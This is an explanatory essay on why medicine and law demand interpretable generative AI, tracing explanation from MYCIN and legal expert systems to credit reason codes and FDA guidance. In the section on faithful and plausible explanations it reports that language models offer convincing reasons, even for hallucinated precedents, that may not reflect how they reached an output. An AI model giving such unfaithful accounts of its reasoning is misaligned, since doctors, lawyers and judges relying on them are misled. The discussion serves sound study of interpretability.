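# Why healthcare and law demand interpretable generative AI, and the history of that demand

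## What it means to interpret a system that writes text

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand why an AI system produced a particular output. Doctors, lawyers, courts and regulators have asked for it for about as long as they have used computers for advice, because they act on that advice in decisions about other people's lives and are accountable for the results. For decades the advice mostly took a fixed form, such as a diagnosis from a closed list or a risk score. Generative AI produces new text, images or sound, and its output has no fixed form. In clinics and law offices, the term usually refers to a large language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time and responds to almost anything a user types.

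Suppose a woman of 70 comes into hospital with a fever, a raised white cell count and a suspected kidney infection. Her notes mention a rash after penicillin in childhood. The doctor on duty asks the hospital's AI assistant what to give her, and it recommends ceftriaxone, an antibiotic related to penicillin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes a similar program in its January 2026 guidance on decision support, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). That program recommends one specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

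Suppose also that a lawyer's client spent months in a coma and sued after the legal deadline. The lawyer asks a language model to draft a court filing arguing that the time limit stopped running while the client was unconscious. The draft reads well and relies on one precedent, an earlier decision that the court ought to follow.

Doctors and lawyers both want to know why a model produced the text it did. They may be asking for quite different things, and the usual vocabulary does little to help them say which they mean.

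### Interpretability, explanation, transparency

An explanation is an account of why a system gave an output, offered to a particular person for a purpose. An account that helps an engineer find a fault may be useless to a patient. Transparency is broader than explanation. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, written with the Canadian and British regulators, defines it as the degree to which appropriate information about a device reaches the relevant audiences, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available, logic". By that definition, a manufacturer that publishes honest test results can be fairly transparent about a system that nobody can interpret.

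Other sources define these terms differently, and some contradict each other. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards agency NIST is now revising, uses "explainability" for how a system reached a decision and "interpretability" for why. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) reverses this, using "interpretability" for how a model functions internally and "explainability" for why it made a particular decision. *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, uses "transparency" for telling people that they are dealing with AI and "interpretability" for how understandable and helpful the output is to its user. Many researchers treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms.

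Lipton (2016) concluded in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that interpretability "is not a monolithic concept" and that researchers were calling their models interpretable without defining the term. So a rule or contract that demands "explainability" means little until someone specifies what must be explained and to whom.

### Four things a person may want when asking why

*Documentation* is information about the system as a whole. The three regulators' list includes the intended use and users, the training and test data, the measured performance, and known gaps, such as groups of patients who are scarce in the data. The doctor might learn from it that the assistant did well on kidney infections but that its developers hardly tested it on people with drug allergies. The lawyer might learn whether her drafting tool searches a database of decisions or produces citations from the language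 model alone. But documentation describes performance over many cases, so if the assistant is right 95 times in 100, the doctor cannot tell from the documentation whether its answer about her patient is one of the five errors.

*Cited sources* are the records, studies, statutes or cases that a system offers in support of a statement. Here the assistant would link its recommendation to a passage in a treatment guideline and to the line in the notes about the rash. The doctor can open both and check whether the guideline covers patients with a penicillin reaction, but she cannot see whether the recommendation actually depended on that passage, or what the assistant passed over. Sources are more useful to the lawyer, because a filing draws its authority from the decisions it cites. She can confirm that a precedent exists, read what the court decided and check that no later court has overruled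 it. These checks cover much of what she needs to verify, but they don't show whether the draft left out a contrary decision.

*Stated reasons* are the reasoning that a model writes out in words, before or after its answer. The assistant might add that ceftriaxone suits a suspected kidney infection, that the childhood rash sounds mild, and that the patient has had no recent antibiotics. Even a doctor who distrusts the assistant can use these reasons, because she can check each one against the chart and will often notice if the assistant misread it. In the filing, the legal argument is itself a set of stated reasons, and the court can weigh it regardless of its source. But if the lawyer asks the model why it chose this precedent over others, the reply is more generated text, and it is an open question whether that text describes how the model actually chose.

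The *internal mechanism* is the computation inside the model that produced the output. An account of it could show whether the note about the rash affected the recommendation, or whether the model assembled the citation from fragments of other case names. Documentation and source checks cannot establish either. Even a complete account would not show that the bacteria are susceptible to ceftriaxone or that the precedent is still good law, because these are facts about a patient and a legal system that someone has to check outside the model.

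Debevoise distinguishes five kinds of explainability. "Design" and "data" explainability are mostly matters of documentation, and "model" explainability concerns the internal mechanism. "Process" explainability is a record of who prompted the tool and who reviewed the result, which a law office can keep whatever model it uses. "Rationale" explainability is ambiguous. The firm defines it as the factors that the model weighed most heavily, which read literally describes the mechanism, but the firm's own example, a lender's letter listing the reasons for refusing a mortgage, consists of stated reasons. With a simple scoring formula, the stated reasons can match the factors that the formula weighed most heavily, which is one reason the distinction was easy to overlook in older systems.

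### A score that comes apart into shares

Take a formula that estimates the probability that a patient has a bacterial infection. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), because contributions on that scale can simply be added:

log-odds = −2.0 + 1.0 (if fever) + 1.5 (if raised white cell count)

A patient with both findings scores 0.5, which the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts to a probability of about 62%. Without the raised white cell count, the score would be −1.0 and the probability about 27%. Without the fever, they would be −0.5 and about 38%. If the doctor asks how much the raised white cell count mattered, the calculation itself is the explanation, because a raised count adds 1.5 to every patient's score and so multiplies the odds by about 4.5.

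The shares add up in log-odds, not in percentage points. Dropping one finding lowers the probability by about 35 points and dropping the other lowers it by about 24, but dropping both lowers it by only 50, to 12%. A readable number can also mislead. Lipton, who calls this property of a model decomposability, points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the formula also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. He adds that a linear model with enough inputs can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Still, such formulas have practical appeal. According to Lipton, the American credit-scoring company FICO chose logistic regression, which is this kind of formula, partly because people can interpret it. Whether high-stakes work should use only such models is a separate dispute.

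If the formula adds a further 1.0 when fever and a raised white cell count occur together, the patient's score rises to 1.5, which is 3.5 above the starting value of −2.0. Deleting the white cell count lowers the score by 2.5 and deleting the fever lowers it by 2.0, but these add up to 4.5 because they count the joint effect twice. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages an input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added, assigns 2.0 to the white cell count and 1.5 to the fever. Both 2.5 and 2.0 are defensible answers for the white cell count, and the formula does not determine which to use. A single interaction between two inputs therefore turns each one's share from a number anyone could read off the formula into an estimate that depends on the method.

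### How a language model produces a sentence

Interactions occur nearly everywhere in a language model. The model first splits its input, here the doctor's question and the patient's notes, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens' vectors.

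The operation that does this is self-attention, which Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, set out in a single line:

Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The layer computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. These form the rows of Q, K and V, and d is the length of a query. Multiplying queries by keys measures how well each token matches every other token. The softmax function turns these matches into weights that sum to one. The token's new vector in Z is the weighted average of the values, so after a few layers the vector for "rash" also includes some information from "penicillin" and "childhood".

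After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After the words "I recommend", the first piece of "ceftriaxone" might get 60% and the first piece of another drug's name 20%. The program picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next token.

The model's computation does not produce a list of each input's share in the answer. In the risk score, the 1.5 is the same for every patient, but self-attention computes its weights afresh from the text, so the influence of "penicillin" depends on whether the word "no" comes before it. The results then pass through many more layers, and a large model has billions of adjustable numbers. The model also writes its answer piece by piece. Once it has written the first piece of "ceftriaxone", that piece becomes an input to everything after it, including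 the sentence that justifies the drug. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to the way the model spreads what it has learned over high-dimensional states in deeply stacked layers. A developer can print every number in the model, but there is no reason to expect any one of them to represent the white cell count.

Researchers can still estimate how important each input token is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several families of methods that score each token. Some delete or mask a token and measure the change in the output, some use gradients (how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the token's vector), some fit a simple model to the complicated one's behaviour near a single input, and some approximate Shapley values. These are rival estimates of the kind that the modified score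 already required. Scores for single tokens also miss interactions between tokens. In Sun's fact-checking example, highlighting a name does not show that its appearance in both the claim and the evidence supported the verdict. Other methods examine the model's internal workings, by training small classifiers to detect what a layer encodes or by tracing the parts of the network that carry out a task.

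### What else is new with generative systems

Some AI systems were already hard to interpret before generative AI. A neural network that sorts X-rays is one example, but according to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), people generally consider such models reproducible, "even if not fully explainable or transparent". They take structured inputs and perform a set task, whereas a generative system accepts free text and can output a diagnosis, a letter or a question to the user. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, which is not guidance, asking for public comment on how to regulate generative AI-enabled medical devices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency recognises that open-ended systems may be difficult to evaluate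 comprehensively before they reach the market, and that a chat may start with general information and become more directive. Documentation of tested uses will then omit some of the ways people actually use the system.

Outputs also vary between runs because the program picks each token at random, weighted by probability. Two doctors who type the same question about the same patient may therefore get different drug recommendations. Developers can reduce this variation, for instance by making the program always pick the most likely token. If answers still vary, an explanation of one may not apply to the next.

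One company trains a general model, often called a foundation model, and others build products on it. The firm selling a hospital its assistant is usually not the one that trained the model. The FDA observed in 2024 that the training datasets are frequently so large that developers cannot know everything in them. The general model may also change after a product has been built on it. The 2026 discussion paper suggests a voluntary file in which the foundation model's developer would give the FDA confidential information for product makers to refer to in their applications, which would help the regulator more than the doctor.

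The last novelty is that a language model will give fluent reasons for anything on request, and this novelty is the easiest to mistake for a solution. Older software gave explanations only if somebody had built them in. A language model will even give reasons for a hallucination, which is false or unsupported generated content presented as fact. It can explain why the precedent in the filing is relevant even if that precedent does not exist. Debevoise's lawyers expect that a model will answer when asked why it gave an output, but that the answer "almost certainly won't be accurate".

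### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that readers often confuse. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately reflects how the model reached its output. If the assistant writes that it chose ceftriaxone because the childhood rash was mild, any doctor would find that plausible, but the explanation is faithful only if the mildness of the rash actually led the model to choose the drug. One rough check is to change the notes to describe a life-threatening reaction and run the question several times. If the recommendation never changes, the mildness of the rash probably wasn't the reason for it.

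Reading the explanation more carefully cannot replace such a check, because Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because the nicer-looking ones accompany correct answers, but every highlight would misrepresent the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, since it has to simplify, and they would rather measure how faithful it is.

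How much faithfulness matters depends on how the explanation is used. A judge who reads the lawyer's filing assesses the argument on its merits, so it doesn't matter how the model arrived at it. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible outcome, because the judge is relying on grounds that had no part in the prediction. The doctor's case falls between these two. If she confirms independently that the rash was mild, an unfaithful explanation leaves this patient no worse off, but she has learned nothing about how the assistant will treat the next patient with an allergy.

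"Faithful" also has another meaning, which can cause confusion. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that work on hallucination often applies the word to output that stays true to the user's input. A summary can be faithful to the medical record in that sense even if nobody knows how the model produced it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that training on human feedback may work against faithful self-explanation, which is a reason to expect language models to favour plausible explanations.

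Plausibility is a worry partly because people don't check everything. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on a suggestion because it came from an automated system, and the FDA guidance in Innolitics' transcript distinguishes two resulting errors. In an error of commission, the person follows bad advice, as when the doctor gives ceftriaxone although an older letter in the file records a severe reaction, or the lawyer files a citation she never looked up. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because no prompt came. For example, the doctor orders no blood culture, or the lawyer never searches for the contrary decision. The guidance adds that the bias grows when a decision is urgent, since there is less time to consider anything else. The opposite of automation bias is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.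 General suspicion would reject good advice along with the bad.

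## Explanation in the first medical and legal expert systems, 1970 to 1990

In 1973 Anthony Gorry, who worked on medical software at MIT, argued that programs should explain their advice so that experts could improve them. His group had written a program that advised on acute kidney failure by decision analysis, which compares actions by the probability and value of their outcomes. The program chose well, but Gorry thought the method suited only small, well-defined choices. He expected more from programs that reasoned with medical concepts, and he named explanation as one of the main problems to solve first. Such a program, he argued, had to show experts "the steps in a deduction and the facts employed" in a physician's terms, so that they could correct a wrong step or fact themselves.

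Gorry was thinking of the specialists who would supply and repair a program's knowledge. A Stanford group that was then building MYCIN, a program for choosing antibiotics, extended his argument to the doctors who would consult it. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the group's 1984 book on MYCIN, recounts this and calls Gorry's essay a landmark. The researchers admit in the chapter that they can no longer recall when they first made explanation a goal. It seemed "immediately intuitive" to them that doctors would want explanations, and they did not survey any doctors about it until 1980.

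### From a debugging command to WHY and HOW

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that reasoned with rules drawn from human experts. Its rule 9 was that if an organism is Gram-negative (the result of a staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is *Neisseria*. The rule had a certainty factor of 0.8, a measure of how strongly the conclusion would hold if both conditions were definitely true. The program worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules for drawing conclusions about an organism's identity, and each condition in those rules became a new goal. It had no rules for some facts, such as the result of a stain, so it prompted the doctor for them.

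Every question on the screen therefore had a particular rule behind it. Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's creators, added a command called RULE that displayed this rule, as an aid to debugging. It showed the rule in the programming language LISP. The first condition of rule 9, for example, appeared as `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`. The researchers realised at their weekly meetings that an English version would partly justify the question to a doctor. Translation was manageable because all the rules drew on a library of only 60 basic functions. Each function had an English template with blanks for the program to fill in, so the condition from rule 9 became "The gram stain of the organism is gramneg".

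This was all MYCIN could explain when the first journal article about it appeared in 1973. Over the next two years Randall Davis turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the commands worked. During a consultation MYCIN kept a "history tree", a record of each goal, the rules it had tried and why any of them had failed. WHY moved up this tree towards the main goal, and HOW moved down it.

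Their main example concerns a bacterium grown from a patient's blood. MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY instead of answering. The program first restates the question at length, to show her how it has interpreted WHY, and then displays rule 37 in two parts. The first part lists what is already established about the organism, which is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The second part gives the condition still to be checked and the conclusion that would follow. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

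The doctor types WHY again to ask why the family matters. MYCIN displays rule 3, which uses the family to determine the organism's identity. The blood culture came from a sterile source, so if the organism grows in the same air conditions as a member of the family, there is strong evidence (0.9) that it is that member.

She can also ask how the program arrived at the findings it treats as settled. The lines of the display are numbered, so she types HOW 1.3 to ask about the finding that the organism is facultative. MYCIN replies that rule 27 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When she types HOW 1.1, about the Gram stain, the reply is "You said so", with a reference to question 11. MYCIN's explanations end at facts the user entered. If she has misread the slide, the display will show where the Gram stain entered the reasoning, but not that her reading was wrong.

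After the consultation, doctors could type questions in ordinary English, including why MYCIN had rejected a possibility. The program matched each question against about 50 patterns and a dictionary of some 1,400 words. In one example, a user asks why it ruled out streptococcus, and it answers that the only relevant rule applied only to round organisms, while this one was a rod. For *E. coli*, it showed that the user's own answer had set the certainty at 0.3 and that three rules had then raised it to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74.

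These explanations were faithful by the definition in the previous section, because the rule on the screen was the one the program was using. Other programs displayed "canned text", sentences that a programmer had written in advance and attached to parts of the code. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) points out that if somebody changes the code but not the sentences, the explanation no longer matches what the program does. MYCIN's method prevented this, but its explanations could still be tedious. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1982) notes that most answers covered a single rule. A user who wanted a summary of several rules had to type a number after WHY, and few did.

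### Five reasons for wanting explanations

In the 1984 chapter, the builders list five overlapping reasons why an expert system should explain its reasoning: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Builders had to understand the system's knowledge to maintain it, and users needed the same understanding to use it effectively. The system needed constant debugging because people added rules a few at a time. Explanations could also educate users, who would probably return to a system that had taught them something. They helped with acceptance because users and managers who found the reasoning sensible in several test cases would be more likely to trust it in new ones.

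The MYCIN group linked persuasion, which concerned the case at hand, to responsibility. They wrote that a person who consults a program should understand its conclusions well enough to accept responsibility for acting on them. In their view, doctors answer both morally and legally for what they do to patients. A doctor therefore has to see why a recommendation is appropriate, and may sometimes need persuading that it is. American lenders already had a legal duty to give reasons when they refused credit, but the group based its argument on what doctors owe their patients.

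A plausible explanation is enough to persuade, but debugging requires one that matches the system's actual reasoning. MYCIN could use the same mechanism for both purposes because it produced only one account of its reasoning.

None of the five reasons expressly mentions helping a doctor reject bad advice. Swartout, who worked at MIT, came closer when he wrote that a program's rules of thumb may fail in unusual cases, so a suspicious user should be able to ask what methods it used and why. An explanation could also help users notice that they were pushing a system beyond its expertise.

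### What physicians said they wanted

*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) provided the first systematic evidence on what doctors wanted. Its questionnaire went to two groups of physicians. The first group had registered for a two-day course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980, and 85 of them (90%) replied. The second was a random sample of 149 physicians, 57 of them Stanford faculty members and 92 affiliated doctors from the surrounding community, and 61 (41%) replied, for a total of 146 physicians. Another 29 people on the course, who worked in medical research or computing but were not physicians, also returned the form.

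One part of the questionnaire contained fifteen statements about what a consultation program should be able to do. Respondents marked each from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which Teach and Shortliffe scored from −2 to +2. These are some of the average ratings:

| A consultation program should… | Physicians (146) | Non-physicians (29) |
|---|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 | 1.78 |
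| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 | 1.52 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 | 1.48 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 | −0.26 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 | 0.00 |

The physicians rated explanation highest, and their ratings varied less on it than on any other statement. Specialty, type of practice and experience with computers made no significant difference to these ratings. Half of the course participants filled in the form again after the course. Their average demand had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, but the order of importance was unchanged. In another part of the survey, physicians thought it slightly more likely than not that patients would blame the program for errors in their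 care.

The questionnaire ratings do not quite support Teach and Shortliffe's conclusion that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was. A doctor who disagrees that a program should *never* misdiagnose accepts that programs, like human consultants, cannot be perfect. That doctor could still prefer a program that is right 95% of the time and gives no reasons to one that is right 80% of the time and explains its advice. The questionnaire did not include that choice or specify what sort of explanation the doctors would get.

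A survey of preferences also cannot show whether explanations would lead doctors to use a program or to make better decisions with it. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the 1984 book, the MYCIN group writes that it could not prove that explanations made a difference without controlled studies in a working clinic, and that it had relied on intuition. Researchers ran such trials much later.

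The result may also not extend far beyond Stanford. Nearly all the respondents were academics or had academic ties, and more than half had signed up for a course taught by people who were building such programs. Teach and Shortliffe say in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to the whole profession, yet in their recommendations they see no reason to expect a markedly different result from a national survey. The group's later chapter on explanation refers to a survey of 200 physicians, but the study it cites had 175 respondents, of whom 146 were physicians.

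### Rules without their reasons

The most damaging criticism of MYCIN's explanations came from William Clancey, who had worked on the program's explanation facility. He built a tutoring program called GUIDON that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981), Clancey reports that it was "completely surprising" how little the explanations could do for a student. The rules had performed well in formal evaluations, so they had seemed suitable for teaching.

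One of Clancey's examples is a rule against giving tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug binds to developing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN could display the rule but had no record of the reason, because the program could give the right advice without it. Clancey observes that experts can break a rule in difficult cases because they can reason about its justification. If a young child had a dangerous infection that no other drug would treat, a doctor who knew why the rule existed could weigh discoloured teeth against the child's life.

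Some rules were misleading as well as incomplete. One required that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition was there to stop the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, but it looked like a medical finding. The order of conditions could also matter. A rule about meningitis in patients taking steroids checked first that the infection was meningitis and only then that it was bacterial. This followed a sensible plan of moving from the general to the specific, but the plan was not written anywhere in the system. In other places the order had no medical meaning, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order and often asked one question before another only because its rule had a lower number.

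Clancey did not think writing down every reason would solve the problem. Any causal step can be broken into finer steps, and explaining the tetracycline rule this way soon leads to the theory of chemical bonding. People are satisfied once an explanation reaches something they already accept, such as that nobody wants black teeth. He also found that physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct. A satisfying reason can also be false. Medical students had long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. The account still worked as a memory aid after biologists had discredited it.

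Swartout reached a similar conclusion with a different program. The Digitalis Advisor calculated doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous even in modest excess. When a user asked why it needed the blood calcium level, the program displayed an explanation that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. It could also describe the check itself, which set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 if calcium was above 10. These explanations were accurate, but a doctor couldn't learn from them why calcium should affect the dose.

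Swartout distinguished between describing a step and justifying it. The Advisor could describe what it did, but the programmer had not put the knowledge that justified each step into the program. Swartout compared this to a cook who can bake a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. In informal trials in 1979, he had medical students and doctors in training use the Advisor and ask questions aloud. Some asked how it had calculated a figure, which the program could explain. Others asked why it recommended reducing the dose, and Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

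His solution, XPLAIN, used another program to write the Advisor and record the reasons for what it wrote. The writing program started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals, using general principles and medical facts about causes. One principle was to give less of a drug if the patient has a condition that worsens the drug's harmful effects. When a user asked why the Advisor needed the calcium level, the answer came from the recorded reasons. In Swartout's example, XPLAIN explains that high calcium makes the heart more prone to generate beats outside its normal pacemaker, that digitalis does the same, and that the program therefore reduces the dose. XPLAIN covered only a few of the conditions that affect sensitivity to digitalis, and extending it was laborious because somebody would have to write out the causes and principles for every new field of medicine.

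Clancey's group tried to supply the missing plan in NEOMYCIN, a successor to MYCIN. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes how NEOMYCIN stored the general strategy of diagnosis separately from the medical facts. A doctor who asked why the program had asked about recent hospital stays would learn that it was asking general questions about the patient's history to complete its picture of the case. Wallis and Shortliffe worked on fitting the level of detail to the user. In their prototype, each medical concept had ratings for complexity and importance, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. A user at level 3 who asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones got a chain of two steps and could ask for more.

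### Statutes as rules, cases as arguments

Parts of the law already consist of rules. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated much of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language whose statements have the form "A if B and C". Section 1(1) makes a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect a British citizen if either parent is a citizen or settled there at the time of the birth. In the program, x acquires citizenship on date y if x was born in the UK on y, y is not before the Act's commencement, and x had a qualifying parent on y. A separate program, APES, ran these rules, collected the facts from the user and displayed an explanation on request.

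This approach avoids part of Clancey's objection. The tetracycline rule rests on biology that MYCIN did not contain, but section 1(1) is binding because Parliament enacted it, and a lawyer can compare the program's rule with the text. Sergot and colleagues kept close to the Act's wording partly to increase confidence that their version was accurate, but they still had to fill gaps. The Act treats an abandoned newborn as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise, but the child's date of birth may be unknown. They therefore wrote a rule that makes the child a citizen from the day of discovery, which they acknowledge is an approximation. An explanation based on that rule would present the programmers' assumption alongside the law.

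The Act also uses vague phrases such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English", which Sergot and colleagues did not try to define. Their program assumed that such a condition held and gave a qualified answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. *Argument-Based Explanation of the British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Bench-Capon, Coenen and Orton, 1993) used a separate version of part of the Act, which left the user to decide whether someone was "settled" in the UK and to exercise the Home Secretary's discretion. The explanation ends with "You said so", as MYCIN's did, on points that may well decide a citizenship dispute.

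Bench-Capon and colleagues complained more generally that these systems returned a proof, when a lawyer needs an argument to put to a court or tribunal. The proof gave trivial steps the same weight as important ones. Their own program needed four rules just to establish that a date fell after commencement. Negative conclusions were explained especially badly, because the program treated whatever it could not prove as false. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, notes that Sergot's team thought this acceptable because legislation often specifies all the cases in which a condition holds. But such a program's explanation for why Mario was not born in the UK is that it could not prove he was, when the useful explanation is that he was born in Italy.

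To fix this, they labelled each part of a rule with its role in an argument, following a scheme by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The labels distinguish the facts of the case, the rule that connects them to the conclusion, the source that gives the rule its authority and the exceptions that would defeat it. The program could then hide the date calculations and present the rest in an order a lawyer would recognise. Like the 1986 program, this one was a demonstration, not a tool for legal practice.

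Much law, particularly in the United States and Britain, comes from earlier court decisions and has no fixed list of conditions. HYPO, which Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s, handled trade secret disputes. Ashley and Rissland described each past case by factors that tend to help one side, such as whether the company had told outsiders its secret or whether the defendant had signed a confidentiality agreement. HYPO looked for the past cases that shared the most relevant factors with a new dispute, then produced an argument in three steps. It first cited the best precedent for one side. It then responded for the other side by pointing out how that precedent differed from the new dispute, or by citing a case that went the other way. Finally, it gave the first side's rebuttal.

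HYPO's output was the argument itself, rather than a choice of winner followed by an explanation. HYPO could cite only the cases its developers had entered, so it could not invent a precedent, but it could miss a relevant case or a factor that nobody had thought to record.

### Why the explanations did not bring the systems into use

MYCIN never entered routine use, which its builders attribute to what they call mundane causes. Most physicians were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, a doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a series of typed questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Money was short, two of the medical experts were leaving, and the researchers had lost interest in testing a program whose design they wanted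 to replace.

By late 1978 MYCIN was only a demonstration system, and within five years its knowledge was badly out of date. Drug companies had introduced third-generation cephalosporins, such as ceftriaxone, and MYCIN had no rules for them. It could still explain its recommendations, but a doctor reading the explanations would not have learned that a better drug was available.

Bench-Capon and colleagues, quoting an earlier account, say that a major reason users disliked MYCIN was that it answered their questions inadequately. That may be true of the people who tried it, but the program never reached the wards, so its history cannot show how far better explanations would have helped. ONCOCIN, the next system from MYCIN's developers, suggests that convenience mattered a good deal. It advised on chemotherapy and went into limited use in Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981. It replaced a form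 that doctors had been filling in by hand, took five to seven minutes at the terminal, and largely let doctors decide what to enter. Its designers continued to work on explanation, but they had started by studying how information moved through the clinic.

The other obstacle was reliability. In 1987 William Schwartz, Ramesh Patil and Peter Szolovits reviewed the field in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* and found that few programs, if any, had an active role advising physicians. Medicine was too broad to capture in rules, and new rules interfered with old ones in ways that were hard to predict. Similar systems had done better at tasks such as finding faults in telephone lines, where a missed fault does less harm than a missed diagnosis. Schwartz and his colleagues still thought it unreasonable for a physician to rely on a program without explanations, and wrote that a program, "like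 any consultant, must justify its conclusions" to the doctor responsible for the patient.

Most later developers did not act on that advice. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, found that research on explanation was isolated and seldom reached real applications. Most of the expert systems available to them explained less than MYCIN had in the 1970s.

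## How explanation became a requirement for products, 1970 to 2026

American lenders had to explain their decisions while developers of medical software could still choose whether to. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lender that refused someone because of a credit bureau's report had to name the bureau, so that the applicant could check the file for mistakes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976, soon after MYCIN gained its WHY and HOW commands, Congress extended the ban to race, age and other grounds and gave refused applicants the right to know the specific reasons. The Senate committee behind the amendment expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to state their reasons. It also expected applicants to learn where their credit was weak and to correct lenders who had the facts wrong.

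Under Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, a lender cannot simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary says that the reasons must come from the factors the lender actually scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal one. The commentary also requires the lender to give the true reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant will not see what it has to do with credit. But in Swartout's terms, the lender has to describe its decision, not justify it. It can write "length of residence" without explaining how or why that factor counted against the applicant.

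### From a credit score to a reason code

Lenders could meet this duty with little extra work because a scorecard already contains most of the explanation. It gives points for each fact about an applicant and adds them up. When Fair Isaac, now FICO, launched its general-purpose credit score in 1989, it included reason codes, which are short codes that stand for phrases such as "length of credit history". To choose the codes, the scoring program compares the applicant's points on each factor with a benchmark and reports the largest shortfalls.

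Suppose the pass mark is 195 points and an applicant scores 150:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who barely passed | Shortfall | Maximum points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 55 | 60 | 5 | 75 | 20 |
| Share of card limits used | 30 | 55 | 25 | 70 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | 15 | 80 | 60 |
| Recent applications for credit | 45 | 50 | 5 | 55 | 10 |

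The commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to compare the refused applicant with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average of all applicants, and does not require any one method. By the first comparison, the main reason for the refusal is that she uses too much of her card limits, and the second is her short credit history. If the lender compares her with the maximum instead, the order reverses.

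Even when the factors in a score don't interact, the ranking of reasons depends on a benchmark that the applicant never sees. Some lenders have since replaced scorecards with machine-learning models and use Shapley values, an averaging rule from game theory, to choose the reason codes.

### What Watson for Oncology displayed

No comparable statute required medical software to include explanations, so vendors decided whether to provide them. IBM made supporting evidence a selling point of Watson for Oncology, a program for recommending treatments that it began developing in 2012 with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A doctor entered the details of a patient's cancer, and the program labelled each possible treatment "recommended", "for consideration" or "not recommended". The doctor could open a list of relevant studies and other supporting material for each treatment.

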